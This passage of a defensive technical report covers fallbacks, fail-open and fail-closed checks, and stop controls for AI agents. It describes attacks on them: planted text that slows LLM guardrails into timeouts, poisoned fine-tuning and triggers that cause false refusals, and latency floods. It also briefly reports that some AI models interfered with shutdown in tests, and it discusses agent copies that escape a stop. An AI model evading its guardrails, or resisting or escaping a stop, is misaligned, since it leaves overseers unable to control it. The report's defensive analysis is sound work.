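The most direct defence is to hold the substitute to the same safety standard as the main system. If both let through 1% of harmful requests, forcing a switch gains the attacker little. The tests should give the substitute the same tools and the same part of the conversation that it will have in real use. If the substitute is an older version of the model, the company also has to check that it doesn't bring back a flaw that a later release fixed.

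A substitute that is easier to deceive than the main agent should have fewer permissions. Suppose the main agent can pay up to £10,000 per invoice and approves 1% of fraudulent ones. A fraudster who asks for the maximum gains £100 per attempt on average. With the same limit, a substitute that approves 10% would raise that average to £1,000. The company should therefore lower the substitute's limit to £1,000, which brings the average back to £100. The payment service has to enforce the lower limit, because an attacker might persuade the substitute to ignore a limit set only in its instructions.

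Independent components make it less likely that one fault disables both systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs separate copies of its main services in separate groups of data centres, and avoids updating several groups at once because any change might introduce a fault. The invoice company could update its agent and its simple program in different weeks. The simple program should also have its own login and read the orders directly, not through the agent's software. Using a model from another developer makes some shared faults less likely, but both models could still accept the same forged document.

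Hobbs and colleagues distinguish fallback systems that return to the main controller as soon as the danger passes from latched ones, which wait for a further condition, such as a person's approval. A latch can stop an attacker from moving the system back and forth until something goes wrong, but it could also let a single malicious invoice leave the whole company on a slow substitute until Monday. The company can reduce both risks by switching only the affected supplier's invoices to the substitute, and sending them to a clerk after, say, two switches in a day. It should also record what caused each switch, since a sudden increase in switches may be the first sign of an attack.

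### Why rarely used fallbacks fail

Some engineers prefer to avoid fallbacks altogether. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that a fallback runs so rarely that its faults can stay hidden for years. When it does run, other things are already going wrong, and the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works.

Amazon's website had such a failure around 2001. A new feature showed shipping times, which each web server looked up in a cache, a fast temporary copy of the main database. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping times.

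Testing one server would not have revealed the problem, because the fallback worked well until every server used it. AWS therefore prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program try again. The invoice company can often do something similar. If its suppliers can wait two days for their money, holding the payments for a few hours is safer than letting a weak model send them.

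Some systems cannot simply stop. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a car can pull over, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe state may be circling in clear air. A hospital's drug pump or a power station's controls may also need a substitute that keeps working. Even AWS accepts that some fallbacks are essential, and says engineers should use these in production as often as possible.

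The invoice company could have its simple program assess 20 real invoices every day alongside the agent, with only one of the two allowed to pay. If the program had a fault that affected one invoice in 100, a yearly drill with 20 invoices would have an 18% chance of including an affected invoice, while five days of these daily runs would have a 63% chance. Staff would also need to compare the two sets of decisions, or they could miss a wrong answer that caused no error message.

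Giving the substitute a small share of the work each day doesn't show whether it can handle all of it at once, which was the problem at Amazon. The company therefore also needs to switch all the work to the substitute occasionally, at a quiet time and with staff ready to reverse the switch. The exercise should include the return to the main agent, to check that invoices the substitute has paid don't still appear unpaid when the agent takes over.

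## When checks and stop controls are overloaded or unavailable

A rollback or a switch to a fallback starts only after something signals a problem. Suppose the invoice agent sends every payment to a language model that checks for fraud, and waits up to 30 seconds for a verdict. An invoice arrives with a huge attachment, and the model doesn't answer in time. The software then has to pay or hold the invoice without a verdict.

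A system fails open if it lets actions through when a safety check crashes or is otherwise unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks them. The company running the system faces the same choice when the check raises so many alarms that staff must either ignore some or stop work.

### Failing open and failing closed

The consequences depend on what the system does. The table compares a chatbot, whose filter blocks harmful answers, with a warehouse robot, whose commands pass through a safety check.

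| System | If the check fails open | If the check fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It keeps answering, including requests the filter would have blocked | Nobody gets an answer |
| Warehouse robot | It may carry out a command that injures someone | It stops work, perhaps while holding a heavy load |

Failing open removes the protection, possibly at a moment the attacker has chosen, while failing closed keeps it but lets anyone who can disable the check halt the service. An hour without a chatbot is usually a nuisance, but an unchecked robot can do permanent harm, so the case for failing closed is stronger for the robot. The invoice agent should also fail closed, because a late payment is easier to fix than a payment to a fraudster.

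Developers can make this choice without noticing. A program that blocks an action only when it finds the word "unsafe" in the verdict will let the action through if the verdict is unfinished, while a program that requires the word "safe" will block it. A crashed check can also let an action through. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for a gate between a language model and a robot, warns against a controller that carries out the model's raw command because the gate has crashed, and makes the gate a mandatory part of the route to the motors.

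### Slowing the check down

An attacker can deliberately cause a timeout. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guardrails that use a language model to examine each action before an agent takes it. They found that text planted in material the agent reads could make the guardrail write a far longer analysis than usual, and the agent had to wait for the guardrail to finish.

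In one test, an agent had to complete ten tasks on a shopping website. The attacker controlled only hidden text on the site's pages.

| Condition | Tasks completed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | Checks took 1.3 seconds per step on average |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | Checks took 35 seconds per step on average |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail open | 6 of 10 | 17 checks timed out |
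| Attack, 30-second limit, fail closed | 3 of 10 | The system blocked 34 of 55 actions |

When the system failed open, the agent went through a checkout with ten timeouts and submitted a payment without review. There were only ten tasks, so the small differences in tasks completed could be chance. The unreviewed payment and the 34 blocked actions are better evidence that the attacker gains something whether the system fails open or closed.

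The slowdown depended on which model the guardrail used. The same hidden text made checks take 27.6 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 times with Qwen3.5-9B. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guardrail would not solve the problem, because it follows the planted text more faithfully. But DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoner, slowed down less than GPT-4o-mini, so capability alone doesn't predict the delay. A standard detector for planted instructions missed the text, rating it almost certainly harmless.

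Text planted in a software project's files can also slow every later agent that reads it, because it stays there after the session ends. When the researchers planted such text, the time spent on checks for a typical coding task rose from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes.

### When a slow check becomes an outage

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks that make AI systems slow or expensive to run. They stress that a large slowdown in one component doesn't necessarily stop the whole system. If the component normally takes a fraction f of the total time, and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

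1 + f × (A − 1).

Suppose the invoice company normally takes 20 seconds to process an invoice, including two seconds for the fraud check, so f is 0.1. If the check takes 27.6 times as long, the whole process takes about 73 seconds, or 3.7 times as long. That would miss a one-minute deadline but would hardly matter if suppliers expect their money within two days.

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another. SlowTrack, an attack on self-driving software, provides a rough check of the formula. It made the part that follows objects between camera frames 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. These figures fit the formula if object tracking normally takes about 6% of the camera system's running time.

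A 28-fold slowdown is still dangerous for a moving car. In simulation, SlowTrack caused crashes about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues point out that if a car stopped safely when its camera system was late, a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision.

### False alarms as an attack

A check can also fail by flagging harmless actions, and some checks do this without any attack. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on an AI agent benchmark. The filter caught 54% of planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. If a filter had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking each action, an agent would finish a ten-action task without interruption only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

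Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could cause such false alarms deliberately. In some tests, the attacker added a short piece of text to the template that a program puts around each user's request. In others, the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data, sometimes with a trigger phrase. The researchers counted how often the system rejected harmless general questions and harmless tasks in programming, maths and reasoning.

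| System | Text chosen using the filter's internals | Text chosen by trial and error | Poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 52.7% | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 15.5% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Text optimised against Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to reject only 0.7% of requests. Two existing defences made the attack less successful, but with them the filters caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

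These models are now old, and the attack required considerable access. Someone who can edit a program's template could simply break the program, although Zhang and colleagues note that false refusals are harder to trace than a shutdown.

In later tests on agents and robots, attackers needed less access. The planted project files in Zhou and colleagues' coding test also made the check rate harmless actions as medium or high risk. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which short phrases in a robot's audio input set off its protective stop when there was no real danger. The stop worked as designed, and the attack triggered it in up to 98.3% of attempts.

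As with a forced switch to a fallback, the company can limit the damage by holding only the suspicious invoices. Limiting the damage is harder with a robot, because waiting for a second sensor to confirm a danger could delay a genuine emergency stop. The robot's operator may therefore have to accept some false stops.

### Limits that the model cannot change

A model asked to keep its analysis short may not do so. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish such requests from hard limits, which the surrounding software enforces by ending the work. A hard limit can hold even if an attacker has altered the model. In one attack in the survey, flipping one to four bits in a language model's weights kept it from ending its answers, but an external length limit still cut them off.

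A limit meant to prevent overload has to apply before the time-consuming work starts. If the invoice company limited its fraud check to reporting ten problems per invoice, the check might still read a 500-page attachment to find them. Limiting it to reading 20 pages would save time, but a fraudster could put false bank details on page 21, so the software should send any invoice with unread pages to a clerk.

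A defence against SlowTrack capped how many objects the tracking software tried to match between frames and removed likely false ones. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. With a different tracker, an earlier step that the cap didn't cover still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time. Each step that can become slow therefore needs its own limit. The task also needs an overall limit, because twenty checks that each stop at 30 seconds can still take ten minutes in total.

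Hard limits mainly harm unusual but genuine cases. A simpler check reduces this problem because it finishes sooner. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails added to safe robot tasks in simulation. A guardrail that used only fixed rules added almost no time, while those that made one call to a specialised model per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. The slowest, which used a language model to examine every low-level action, added 22.81 seconds. But fixed rules miss attacks that depend on context, so a company that relies on them gives up some protection even when its checks aren't overloaded.

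### Separate capacity for monitoring

When several agents share one guardrail, an attack on one delays the others. Zhou and colleagues tested four agents sharing a guardrail that handled one request at a time. One poisoned agent occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the group's total output fell by 23.3%.

Delays grow quickly when a service is nearly full. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request takes, including its wait, is

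1 / (capacity − demand).

If a guardrail can handle 10 checks a second and receives 4.5 a second, each check takes about 0.18 seconds. If demand doubles to 9 a second, each takes 1 second, and at 9.9 a second each takes 10 seconds.

The GateDrain attack, also in the survey, exploited this effect. It targeted devices that answer easy inputs themselves and send uncertain ones to a shared cloud model. Small changes to images raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, roughly doubling demand on the cloud model. In a case study of a service near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew more than tenfold.

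The obvious defence is to reserve capacity for trusted users and for monitoring. The invoice company could run its fraud check on separate machines, so that a busy agent can't slow its own check. It would have to pay for machines that sit partly idle and still decide who gets the reserved capacity. In the GateDrain study, reserving capacity protected users with verified accounts but not the rest. A limit on all unverified traffic then cut the longest delays during a flood from many false accounts from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the system also rejected 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%.

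### Graded restrictions

When an agent's check is unavailable, a system can also limit what the agent may do without stopping it completely. The invoice agent might have these levels.

| State of the fraud check | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Working normally | Pay invoices up to £10,000 |
| Slow or timing out | Pay known suppliers up to £500 each, and £5,000 a day in total |
| Unavailable for an hour | Read and sort invoices, but pay nothing |
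| Signs of an attack | Nothing, because staff have stopped it |

Without a daily total, an attacker who can slow the check could send any number of £500 invoices. With it, they can take at most £5,000 a day at that level. The company also has to build and test four modes instead of two, and an error in the rules for switching between them could leave the agent with too much freedom.

Sometimes it is safest to continue with an earlier plan. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a mobile phone network in which a language model makes plans but not time-critical decisions. If the model times out, a local controller keeps following its last validated plan and records the failure for staff to review. This works unless conditions change so much that the old plan becomes harmful.

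*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) reports a guard that reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The guard restricts the driving model's commands but can't plan a better route. When the model steers into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remains, the guard stops the car, which then fails to finish in time instead of crashing. On a real road, stopping there might not be safe either.

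### Stop controls

If restrictions aren't enough, staff need a way to stop the system. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop command has to travel by a path the agent cannot change. A message in the agent's conversation works only if the agent obeys it, and the agent could alter a stop script kept in a folder it can edit. The invoice company could put the switch at the payment service, which would refuse all of the agent's requests once the switch was used. Only staff accounts should be able to turn payments back on.

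A stop command also has to reach every running copy of the agent. The agent may have started helper programs, and the server may automatically restart any program that stops. An outbox may still hold payments for another program to send. The software that starts the copies should keep a list of them, since a compromised agent could leave some out of its own list.

Revoking the agent's credentials helps stop copies that nobody has found. But some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked, so a hidden copy with a one-hour token could keep making payments for up to an hour. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this risk but make the company depend more on its login service. The clerk and the recovery system need their own credentials, or revoking the agent's would lock them out too.

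A network fault could also prevent the stop command from arriving. To guard against this, the payment service can grant the agent permission for five minutes at a time and require the staff's control system to renew it. If the renewals stop at a rate of 10,000 payments a day, about 35 more payments could go out before the permission expires. However, a fault in the control system would also halt payments, which gives an attacker another target.

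Finally, stopping has to leave the equipment or data in a safe state. Cutting the power to a robot arm could make it drop its load. When its main check is unavailable, *AuthGuard-R* therefore allows a few pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping movement, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked position or calling a person. A separate policy permits each action only under narrow conditions, because moving to a "safe" position could hurt someone. Before the invoice company resumes anything, it needs to finish or cancel any half-made database changes and check doubtful payments with the bank, as it would after a restore.

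### Human takeover

People who take over from an agent must be able to handle the workload. Suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and the fraud check wrongly blocks 10% of them. If a clerk needs three minutes for each blocked invoice, the 1,000 invoices require 50 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time clerks. An attacker who can raise the rate of false alarms can overwhelm the clerks without tampering with the agent. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) similarly warns that robots that defer to people too readily can overload operators and cause delays.

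The company can reduce the load by deciding in advance which invoices to handle first. Clerks might deal with wages and urgent suppliers and leave the rest until the check works again. Some suppliers would then wait longer, including those whose invoices the check had blocked by mistake.

Time also limits what a human supervisor can do. A clerk can spend ten minutes reading about an invoice before deciding, but someone supervising a robot may have only seconds, so the robot has to reach a safe state by itself before the person takes over.

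Staff should rehearse taking over from the agent and handing work back to it, as they would with any other fallback. The rehearsal should start by stopping the agent at an unexpected moment, with its dashboard and usual explanations switched off. Rehearsing takes staff away from their normal work and may delay real payments, but a company that skips it may not discover until an attack that the only person who knew the manual process has left.

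### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't mention revoking credentials or finding extra copies, but a stop that missed a running copy would not really halt the system.

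Backups are less strictly regulated. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system's robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act therefore does not require such plans in every case. Recital 75, in a copy published by DATUREX, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or goes outside set boundaries. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, a requirement that could cover some of the attacks described here.

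These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the EU postponed them in an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
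| Systems built into products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |

The original date was 2 August 2026. The fields Cuatrecasas names don't include paying suppliers, so the invoice agent may fall outside these rules. The 2028 date may not apply to a warehouse robot, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case.
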